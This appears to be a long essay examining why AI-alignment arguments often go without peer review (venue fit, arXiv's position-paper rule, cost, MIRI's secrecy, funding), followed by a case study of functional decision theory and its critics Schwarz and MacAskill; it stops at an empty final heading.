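Both are fairly likely, because conferences recruit referees heavily from people who already publish with them, so a subject with few accepted papers will also have few qualified reviewers. The commenter who mentioned the new safety keywords said the same process would add reviewers as safety papers were accepted, since their authors would review under those keywords the following year. The commenter also said that a safety researcher could already expect reviewers who were on average neutral or even mildly sympathetic. If that's right, authors who stay away from conferences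 help cause the shortage of competent referees they complain about. Any one of them could still be right to stay away, since a single submission won't change the pool of reviewers.

People with the relevant expertise exist. Shimi wrote that the only real peer review he saw of this kind of research came from knowledgeable colleagues, in Google documents that authors shared privately. They could presumably write referee reports if an editor knew whom to ask. The shortage of referees may therefore be mostly a problem of matching papers with readers, which an editor could reduce by looking outside the usual pool. Because the comments are private, the only evidence of review an outsider can see is the list of people thanked at the end of a paper.

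### Delay and dislike

On speed, the AAAI alignment track planned to do somewhat better than the four months that the forum commenter would have considered good. Full papers were due on 1 August 2025. AAAI planned to announce the first rejections six weeks later, on 12 September, and the final decisions were due on 8 November, 99 days after the submission deadline. But an author who missed that deadline might have had to wait for another conference, and philosophy journals can take far longer.

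Slow peer review is a good explanation for why authors post their work on a forum first, but a poor one for why an argument remains unrefereed five years later, because authors can usually post a preprint and submit the same paper to a journal. A year's delay matters if people will have lost interest in the question by then, but the central arguments about whether advanced AI would pursue unintended goals have been in dispute for much longer than a year.

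The claim that referees dislike the subject outright is the hardest of the five to establish. A rejection doesn't show dislike, because most submissions to a leading conference fail. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026, or 27.4% of those submitted, and rejected 8,408; authors withdrew most of the rest. Three rejections from such a conference are ordinary for an alignment researcher. To detect prejudice, somebody would have to compare acceptance rates for papers of similar quality, or submit two versions of one argument, with and without the words that referees supposedly dislike.

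The commenter who found reviewers fairly neutral still thought that certain papers were very hard to publish, including *Logical Induction*. He guessed that about two great papers a year couldn't get into top AI journals. He had no fixed trigger for founding a new journal, but he wanted four conditions mostly met: more than twenty such papers a year, a much larger output of safety papers, well-established professors willing to edit the journal, and a real chance that someone else would otherwise start a worse one. The figure of two is one person's estimate from 2021, and it leaves out papers that were sound but not great. Still, it suggests that even someone sympathetic to the field thought the venues were shutting out a small number of finished papers. That can't explain why most of the writing on the forums went unrefereed, since most of it never took the form of a paper.

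Another reply to Shimi offers an explanation that assumes neither prejudice nor bad work. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe often pick a topic because they think it's important and academics neglect it. If the topic becomes respectable, they tend to move on. Their work will then always be in areas with few referees and low academic standing. A sceptic could answer that academics sometimes neglect a topic because they have looked at it and found nothing worth studying, and that neglect alone can't show which explanation is right.

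### arXiv's rule on position papers

Since October 2025, the rule in *Attention Authors* has required position papers and reviews in computer science to pass peer review before arXiv will post them, which makes it harder to publish an argument without a journal or conference. Authors must send proof of review, and 404 Media, quoting the announcement, reports that moderators will probably reject a paper without it. The outlet corrected its first version, which gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review. Authors can still post ordinary research papers as before, including papers on the social effects of technology.

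The restriction isn't formally new. As The Decoder explains, position papers were never on arXiv's official list of accepted types, but moderators used to let some in at their discretion. They became stricter because language models had made such papers quick to produce, and because arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. None of this suggests hostility to AI risk as a subject. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv also typically doesn't accept opinion pieces or proposals for future research in any field, a rule that would cover many research agendas.

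The change matters a good deal to someone who has written, say, an essay on why AI systems might hide their goals. Previously, the author could try to post it on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers would find and cite it, and then choose whether to submit it to a venue. Now a venue has to accept it first, so the author can still send it to a position paper track but can't post it on arXiv during the months of review, or afterwards if the referees reject it.

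University staff may be able to post a paper that arXiv won't take in their university's repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to deposit such papers and get a permanent identifier straight away. Many independent researchers have no university repository, and a forum is the easiest alternative. A philosophical essay could go to PhilPapers. *The Alignment Journal* requires a preprint of every submission, and PhilPapers is one of the repositories it accepts. The journal also makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow, so arXiv's rule needn't keep anyone from submitting to the journal.

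The rule makes a recent position paper in arXiv's computer science category more likely than an older one to have been refereed. Moderators still have to decide what counts as a position paper, and they might accept an essay built around a theorem as ordinary research. The rule can't explain why anything written before late 2025 went unrefereed. Even now it restricts only where authors can post, and they can still submit to any journal.

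### Philosophy and theory journals

Most of the complaints don't hold for philosophy journals. These journals regularly publish arguments without data, so their referees are unlikely to ask for a benchmark result. Decision theory and ethics are established specialities with referees experienced in finding bad inferences. Theory journals in logic and computer science can check proofs. If conferences mistreat this work because it is abstract reasoning, as defenders say, these journals should be able to judge it.

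Some of this work has appeared in journals. "Cheating Death in Damascus" was eventually published in one, and Cohen named *Synthese* as a likely home for arguments about AI risk. "The message hidden within the pattern", a refereed journal article, directly discusses the alignment of superintelligent systems and begins by observing that people usually treat alignment as an engineering problem. Neither abstraction nor the word "superintelligent" is therefore enough to keep a paper out of every journal, though these examples don't show how many similar papers journals rejected.

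The founders would reply that referees at such journals don't know the problems behind the work. A referee might find a proof correct and still reject the paper, because journals select for importance and the referee can't see why the result matters. This is a real obstacle, but an author can often overcome it by explaining the motivation in terms a philosopher would accept. Anyone who claims that a theorem bears on the fate of humanity should give outsiders that explanation anyway.

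Papers that mix fields are harder to place. A philosopher may be unable to judge a claim about how training changes a neural network, while a machine-learning researcher may not follow the decision theory. A journal editor can choose one referee from each field. Conferences have less freedom because they assign papers to reviewers they recruited in advance. So if conferences reject a mixed paper, its author has a reason to try a journal.

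The remaining problems are slowness and the unfinished state of much forum writing. When the founders announced their journal, a researcher asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. The cautious reply was that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective criteria, and that appearing even slightly soft could hurt it. The scope in *The Alignment Journal* includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but its editors will decline without review "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution".

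Even sympathetic people who set up a venue for this literature would therefore reject some of it. There may be no venue that fits an exploratory essay, but the main reason is that the author hasn't yet committed to a claim that a referee could check.

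## Cost, secrecy and habit, and what each account predicts

Some authors have a finished argument and a journal that would consider it, but still don't submit. University researchers put up with refereeing partly because jobs and promotions depend on it. Many people who write about AI risk work for non-profits or companies, or on their own, and for them a journal article can be a lot of work for little reward. They may decide not to submit for that reason, even if they aren't afraid of the referees.

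### The price of a journal article

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, had this argument in 2011, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had no position there yet, argued for publishing in journals in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011). He pointed out that in ten years the institute had published nothing in an established refereed journal. He expected journal articles to make it more credible and to save its staff from answering the same basic questions repeatedly. He also wanted the criticism that publication would bring, because he thought some of it would be valid.

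Muehlhauser warned that writing for mainstream journals would be a slog, because an author would have to read hundreds of papers to absorb the style and learn what philosophers already called each idea. His example was a 2004 paper by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky called this "extrapolating" what people want. Suppose someone picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Telling them so changes which box they want, but not how much they want the diamond. If they had grown up in different company, they might not want diamonds at all. Yudkowsky used one word for both changes, and Muehlhauser thought that this would keep the paper out of mainstream journals. Separating them takes more than formatting, because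 an AI that corrects people's mistakes is much easier to defend than one that acts on values they don't yet have.

A month later Muehlhauser had changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), he argued that papers posted on websites seemed to get more attention than papers in journals, and that it was easier to collaborate with academics who already knew how to publish. By December he was running the institute, and in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he added that publishing in a journal takes between four months and two years, and that authors spend dozens of hours "tweaking" a paper after writing up its core ideas. Nobody at the institute needed publications to get tenure. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers remained unwritten because nobody had time to write them.

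He also cited the Polymath Project as a faster way to work. In 2009, 27 people solved a hard mathematical problem in 37 days by posting 800 comments on a blog, though months of tidying up remained. But the participants included two Fields medalists, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid. People arguing about what advanced AI would want have fewer chances to settle a disagreement that way.

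Muehlhauser doesn't fit the claim that one commenter on the April post quoted from a speaker at a sceptics' conference: people who haven't passed peer review almost certainly can't, and it's rarely because they have better things to do. In June 2012 he disowned both of his 2011 posts. He now thought that writing papers forced him to write clearly, and that papers reached busy scientists who use peer review to decide what to read. Reviewers had significantly improved two of his book chapters. He expected plenty of journals to accept the institute's papers, and some already had, but he would still withdraw a paper if a journal required thirty hours of revisions he considered useless.

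This explanation appeals only to cost, not to secrecy or habit, and it comes from someone whose work had passed review and who believed venues existed. It's also hard to reconcile with the venue-mismatch account, at least for work the institute wrote up as papers. Muehlhauser said most of its research discussion took place on mailing lists and forums and in conversation, and he never claimed a journal would print that.

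### The exchange over Krueger's post

The same argument resumed in 2023 under David Krueger's post about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in machine-learning venues. He answered each of their reasons, arguing that by talking only to each other they were missing people who might have valuable expertise, and that they could learn to write the papers or hire someone to help. When they told him that nobody had the time or the desire, he concluded that funders should make their grants conditional on readable results. More cynically, he added that not publishing protects a research area, because newcomers have to go through the people already in it, and stronger competitors are less likely to turn up and make their work obsolete.

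One full-time alignment researcher replied that after two years in the job he had written no refereed papers about this work, had no plans to, and thought the decision was clear. He argued that for some projects, getting the results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the time left for research and explaining it to colleagues, and that the harm would be greater if the need to publish affected which projects people chose. Instead, he wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them questions, and sometimes asked them to comment on a draft about their work.

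Someone who writes for both journals and forums answered that the costs were real but that he had to think more clearly for refereed work. He thought forum authors could easily believe they were making progress when referees would quickly have shown that the work was half thought out or somebody had already done it. He also worried that many of them had never written a refereed paper and so weren't really weighing the costs against the benefits.

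That last point is a good one, because people who have never submitted anything can only guess how long it takes and how much they would learn. The researcher who emailed neuroscientists had a doctorate and was probably better informed than most. His critic called him unusually proactive and thought the typical forum author would benefit from more outside contact of this kind.

Krueger's theory about keeping out competitors is less convincing because, as another commenter pointed out, anyone can read the research for free on the Alignment Forum. A third commenter suggested that people find academic writing boring and frustrating, and so exaggerate how much effort it takes. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. Boredom seems the likelier explanation, and authors can find academic writing boring without fearing referees. But because boredom may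 lead them to exaggerate the effort, their own estimates of it deserve some suspicion.

Even a free article can be hard for outsiders to check. One participant had shown forum articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason. Others said the text had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to call it wrong. An author who wants expert criticism without going through a journal may still have to do much of the work of writing a paper.

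### Research withheld as dangerous

In November 2018, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its results private. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stayed inside the institute unless someone decided to release it, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI worried that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. The *2018 Update* explains this worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes a calculation safer but no faster, and publishing something similar about AI would be harmless. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of these its results would resemble.

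Besides avoiding danger, MIRI wanted to spend its time on research rather than exposition, and to be free of pressure to justify its intuitions to wide audiences. Its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. In an aside, the *2018 Update* complained that no venue in AI would take a paper whose main result was that its authors were now less confused about something. The policy therefore combined secrecy, concern about the time exposition takes, and the lack of a suitable venue. A sceptic could also see something close to evasion in it, since justifying intuitions to people who don't share them is much of what refereeing requires.

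Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Outside experts might have helped identify the cause, though MIRI would have had trouble finding people who understood the work. A group mainly concerned with hiding weakness wouldn't have announced the failure. But because MIRI kept the ideas private, outsiders couldn't learn from the announcement which ones had failed.

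MIRI's secrecy was never complete. Its researchers kept posting some theory publicly, and one of their papers came out in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

Secrecy can explain why some research is never made public, but not why a public forum post went unrefereed, because anything too dangerous for a journal is also too dangerous for the Alignment Forum. A layperson should be more concerned when a public argument relies on private results, for instance when an author says that years of unpublished work have made an approach look hopeless. The claim may be true, but no reader outside the author's organisation can check it.

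### Preprints and funders

Because machine-learning researchers routinely read and cite preprints, many authors post a preprint and don't submit it for review. One of Krueger's supporters, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning, found forum posts even harder to understand than academic papers. But he also called conference reviewing "atrocious" and advised authors to skip it and post on arXiv. Another commenter, who had helped rewrite and expand two pieces of alignment research into preprints, thought the work was clearly worthwhile. Company researchers need journals even less to find readers. By one count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receive far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any leading American university.

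Commenters on Muehlhauser's April 2011 post argued about Grigori Perelman's famous preprints. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and did not submit it to a journal. Other mathematicians worked through it, and refereed accounts followed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered him its prize only in 2010, because its rules required the solution to stand unchallenged in refereed form for several years. The case shows that a preprint can be sound, and also how much checking other people had to do before anyone relied on it. Most preprints get far less attention, and one commenter asked whether anybody would have noticed the proof if Perelman had been unknown.

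Funders could change these habits by insisting on refereed papers, but Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this work, doesn't seem to have done so with MIRI. In 2016 it found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up its own review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best, and brought in outside reviewers. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a further $3.75 million over three years. In 2020, when MIRI was keeping most of its work private, Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million, about two-thirds of the support MIRI listed for the year. MIRI could therefore pay its staff without a journal's approval, though Open Philanthropy may have learned as much from its private review as it would have from a journal's referees.

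There is less evidence about other funders. *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, a forum post, lists what they ask of applicants: the planned research, the budget and past accomplishments. A refereed paper could count as an accomplishment, but so could a popular forum post. This list is one author's summary, not a survey of grant conditions.

Some people doubt that funders should be stricter. One commenter replied to Krueger that thousands of academics already depend on producing papers, and asked what a dozen more would add. The researcher who wrote for neuroscientists thought that academics often improve their publication records by chasing fashionable topics or splitting one result into several papers, and that this harms their field.

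### When saving time becomes a fault

The hardest case to judge is an author who could publish in a refereed venue, decides it isn't worth the time, and so never faces a hostile expert. This author isn't hiding anything, but a flaw in the argument is just as likely to survive as if the author had avoided referees out of fear.

Part of the trouble is that refereeing takes up authors' time, while other people get much of the benefit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that refereeing takes the author 100 hours and has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a serious flaw. If the author would otherwise waste 300 hours building on the flawed result, the expected saving is 30 hours, so submitting doesn't seem worthwhile. If other researchers would waste 5,000 hours between them, their expected saving is 500 hours, so the field loses when the author sensibly decides not to submit. The loss is smaller if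 forum readers would have found the flaw anyway.

So an author can be at fault without intending to evade scrutiny. This happens when the author asks people to rely on an argument they can't check and hasn't exposed it to competent critics in some other way. Elizabeth Anderson's reason for valuing peer review applies here, because those readers depend on the check whatever the author's motives for skipping it. An author who has no time for referees can still send the argument to two known opponents and publish their replies, or, if even that is too much, present the conclusion as tentative. Someone who does none of this and tells the public that the matter is settled has saved time by leaving readers to rely on an unchecked argument.

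In 2018, MIRI said that it was doing research and not trying to persuade anyone, so few outsiders had to take its conclusions on trust. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a new aim of getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A reader asked how MIRI could expect to convince a wide audience with LessWrong posts instead of journal articles. Another replied that a friendly journalist can get a piece out in weeks, while academic publication takes ten to a hundred times as long. A third objected that MIRI had held these views for decades.

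The objection is strong. An organisation that expects disaster within years has a good reason not to wait for referees before speaking, but it could have submitted its older arguments long ago and kept talking in the meantime. One of MIRI's researchers partly dissented in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and wanted stronger technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI laboratories. MIRI's views now meet plenty of public opposition, but a hostile journalist, unlike a referee, is free to dismiss an argument without reading all of it.

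### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

What an author does is more informative than the reasons the author gives.

| Observation | If the author is evading scrutiny | If no venue fits | If the cost is too high | Can a layperson check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the author submit manuscripts? | No, or only to lenient venues | Often yes, to several venues, unless rejection looked certain | Rarely, but more often if someone else does the paperwork | Seldom, unless the author says so or the venue makes rejections public |
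| Did the author release referee reports? | No, or only the flattering ones | Yes, because they would show the misreadings | There are usually none to release | Yes for whether they exist; judging them often takes an expert |
| Did the author seek out critics? | No, or only sympathetic ones | Yes, by other routes | Yes, when it takes an email and not a year | Partly, from acknowledgements, public debates and commissioned reviews |
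| Did the author answer known refutations? | No, or by repeating the claim | Yes | Yes for the serious ones, perhaps briefly and late | Usually, if both sides are public |
| Does the author submit once a suitable venue opens? | No, and a new excuse appears | Yes, fairly soon | Only if the venue is also quick and easy to use | Eventually, from the papers it publishes |

The first row does little to separate the accounts when an author has never submitted anything. Critics often point this out, but evasion and cost both predict it, as does mismatch if the author gave up in advance. A record of several submissions is more informative because it counts against both evasion and cost.

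For a layperson, the rows on critics and refutations are the most useful. Someone who is only short of time has little reason to avoid a competent opponent who offers to read the paper for free. MIRI does reasonably well here. It let Open Philanthropy's reviewers examine five of its papers, knowing that a bad result could cost it money, and it replied to their comments in public. MIRI chose what it considered its best work, as most authors would, so we can infer little from this about its weaker papers.

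An unanswered refutation reflects worse on an author who keeps repeating the claim than on one who has moved on. A layperson has to be careful about what counts as a refutation, because a confident critic can be wrong. If the critic names a particular step or premise, a reader can see whether the reply addresses it.

Released referee reports can also mislead, because an author may publish two foolish ones and hold back a third in which the referee found a real error. Anyone who relies on them should ask whether the author has released the full set, including the editor's letter.

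The last row can separate cost from mismatch only if the new venue fixes one problem and not the other. A specialist journal that took two years to review a paper would attract authors who had lacked competent referees, but not those who were short of time. *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, which announces a specialist alignment journal, promises rapid review and pay for referees, so the journal would remove part of the cost while also supplying the expertise. Many submissions would therefore fit both explanations. If authors who complained about the lack of a venue still don't submit, neither explanation can account for that without some further reason, such as a dislike of the writing itself or a fear of the result.

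## Two decision theory papers, one rejected and one accepted

Outsiders seldom see a submission, a referee's objections and the replies of the work's defenders, but they can see most of this for one theory in agent foundations. A philosophy journal rejected a paper on the theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and a referee later published his objections. Soares also defended the theory in a paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which a leading journal accepted.

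### Functional decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most philosophers who work on it defend one of two theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act that would cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

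*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, usually shortened to FDT. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Other people or machines may be computing the same function, or may have a good model of it. Under FDT, the agent should ask which output would lead to the best results, given all those copies and models.

They explain the difference with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise she left it empty.

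Under CDT the agent reasons that the million is either there or it isn't, and that nothing she does now can change this. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, her options are worth:

- opaque box only: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Under FDT, *p* differs between the two options, because the predictor's model of the agent gives the same output as the agent's own decision function 99% of the time:

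- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So an FDT agent takes only the opaque box, and she usually leaves with a million dollars. A CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

An EDT agent would also take one box, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor's choice, doesn't depend on how the agent decides.

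Some of the theory's consequences are harder to accept. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent who sees both boxes full still leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the second box is nearly always full for agents who would do this and empty for agents who would take both.

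The theory also has a gap. An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if her decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Because the function is mathematical, this is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling anything other than 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and they have no satisfactory general account of what would follow from one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider it a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one, since mathematicians already reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

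### Schwarz's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the rejected paper and describes its rejection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He recommended that the journal, which he doesn't name, let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised it once and it still had serious problems. Schwarz found that decision understandable. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had a hard time gaining ground among philosophers.

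Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but he says that isn't why he held the paper back, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. His main example is a blackmailer who predicts people very reliably but not perfectly. The victim must either pay $1 once or be ruined, and knows that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

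He also doubts that FDT agents do better. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay lose a dollar, while those who refuse lose everything. Refusers may come out ahead over a whole lifetime because they face fewer demands. But an engineer could get much the same benefit by building a vengeful CDT agent that would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay.

In another of his examples, someone who would be miserable with children is deciding whether to have them. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. If she follows FDT, she therefore has children and ends up worse off than a CDT agent would. A commenter objected in 2022 that this comparison is unfair, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on the answer, so the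 two agents face different problems.

Schwarz decided not to recommend publication because of the paper's quality. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and didn't support its main claims with coherent arguments.

Much of the unclarity concerned what an FDT agent is supposed to imagine. On a common formulation of CDT, the agent asks what would happen if she performed an act. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if an FDT agent asked the same question and reached a different answer. Suppose you can see that the second box is empty. If you took only that box, you would get nothing, at least in ordinary English, yet in much of the paper they maintained that you would get a million. Elsewhere they asked a different question: what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box? Schwarz advised them to use only the second question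 and listed passages they would need to change.

He also wanted more about counterpossibles. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If an FDT agent reasons this way, then from the supposition that FDT recommends taking both boxes, she can conclude that the second box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. The paper didn't explain how to block these inferences.

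The same gap undermined Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce carried over to FDT. Joyce had shown that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain constraints will maximise a kind of expected utility. Schwarz pointed out that Joyce assumes an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something. They don't if she supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of the arithmetic that refutes it. A further problem is that supposing FDT recommends an act is different from supposing the agent performs it. In the blackmail case, if FDT recommends refusing, the blackmailer probably never makes the demand, so the agent never refuses.

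Schwarz also complained that the authors kept saying FDT "outperforms" its rivals without a neutral measure of performance. At one point they restricted the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. A defender of CDT would reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this definition, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz could find a reading on which FDT agents get more in many fair problems, but he thought that reading was tailored to FDT.

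On scholarship, he said the paper didn't mention two close relatives of FDT, one by Justin Fisher and one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. (The public version does list a 1994 work by Gauthier among its forerunners, so it may differ from the text he refereed.) He found the criticism of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. He said, for instance, that the authors had ignored almost all of the detailed formulations of CDT and treated well-known puzzles as refutations, when most defenders of CDT deny that their theory gets them wrong.

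A rewrite could have fixed most of these faults. The two complaints about counterpossibles and performance are harder to separate from Schwarz's view that the theory is wrong, and a sceptical reader might suspect that he was stricter because he disliked it. But he recommended another round of revision, which a referee trying to keep the theory out of print would be unlikely to do. He thought the paper could probably have been published after a few rounds of major revisions, and that the journal rejected it mainly because it wasn't clear and accurate enough. He denied that it was rejected because the authors were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions.

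### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends FDT over 30 pages of the *Journal of Philosophy*. Soares and Levinstein had presented an early version (Soares and Levinstein 2017) to philosophers at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, when Levinstein was an academic decision theorist with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Levinstein was the first author of the journal version.

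The most important difference from the rejected paper is the choice of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a unified account of decision theory and game theory, and drew consequences for blackmail, voting and the value of information. They also defended leaving $1,000 behind even when a million is visible. Levinstein and Soares concentrate on a narrower set of puzzles where CDT gives unstable or peculiar advice and readers can feel that something has gone wrong without already sympathising with FDT.

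An anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prepared for the journal, begins its criticism of CDT with a puzzle from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose his city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where you will be. You value your life at $1,000. If you are sure which city you will be in, you expect Death there, so CDT favours the other city.

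Before criticising CDT, the authors set out its best available answer, from Joyce. Suppose you start 90% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But noticing this makes you more likely to flee, which makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, so you have to recalculate. You stop recalculating when you are 50.05% confident of staying, because the two options are then worth the same. Joyce holds that you may then do either.

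The authors reply that you may then pay a dollar to flee to a city where you know you will die. They add a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which fleeing is free and someone offers you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Using the coin would give you a 50% chance of survival, when otherwise you are certain to die. But under CDT, buying the coin is worth $499 and at least one of the other options is worth $500 or more, so you should not buy it.

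Their own example goes further. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Surviving anywhere is worth $1,000, so the payoffs in dollars are:

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
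| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Going to Olympus yields less than going to either city, wherever Death is. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out Olympus, whatever CDT's defenders think of Joyce's answer to the earlier puzzle. But Death always goes where you go, so a CDT agent gets 0, while an FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets 500.

This is a better way to argue with specialists than the one Schwarz described. The authors credit the puzzles they borrow, give a named opponent's best reply, and then construct a case where that reply doesn't help. Their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," and they define expected utility by supposing that the agent's algorithm has a certain output, as Schwarz had advised Yudkowsky and Soares to do.

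The manuscript shares some of the rejected paper's faults, though. It has no theory of counterpossibles. The authors admit that FDT needs one to succeed, but they leave it for another discussion and say that the right answers are clear enough in the cases they consider. They still write that FDT agents "outperform" others. The manuscript also uses Ahmed's coin, an example that Schwarz had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for using, arguing that most defenders of CDT don't accept that their theory gets it wrong. If Schwarz had refereed this paper too, he would probably have repeated several of his objections.

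The claims became more modest before publication. MIRI wrote in *New paper* (2017), its announcement of the early version, that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. That isn't true of Mount Olympus, where the authors agree that an EDT agent also climbs and gets 500. CDT and EDT face "fatal counterexamples" in the abstracts of the workshop version and the anonymised manuscript, but the published abstract omits "fatal". A referee may have asked for that change, or the authors may have decided on it themselves.

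### MacAskill's critique

William MacAskill (2019) gave a second academic reading in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, so he was not hostile to people who worry about AI. He calls himself "not much of a decision theorist" and apologises that his note is sloppier than a philosophy paper. He focused on Yudkowsky and Soares but had also read a revised version of Levinstein and Soares's paper.

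MacAskill's best-known objection is a case with two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT tells you to take the left box even though you can see the bomb, because if your algorithm chose that box, she would almost certainly have put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell you to take the better option when you know exactly what each will lead to.

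He also argues that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor might rely on nationality without modelling anyone's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted a version of this in their manuscript, where they say the FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its original appeal, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

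A deeper problem, in his view, is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same there as here, but they compute the same thing in different notation if its meaning is reversed. If only our interpretation determines which is true, then there is no fact about what an FDT agent should do when a predictor simulates her.

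Like Schwarz, MacAskill found the claims about performance too vague to assess. He quoted passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to measure success over a lifetime, on average over repeated trials, in a restricted class of problems, or in possible worlds that the agent isn't in. He suspected they were asking which decision procedure it is best to have, while defenders of CDT and EDT ask which act is right. He also thought that, without an account of its counterpossibles, FDT was closer to a promise of a theory than to a theory.

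The same objections from two specialists are stronger evidence than from one, but MacAskill had read Schwarz's post and refers to it, so the overlap is only partly independent. MacAskill added the bomb and calculator examples himself.

### How defenders replied

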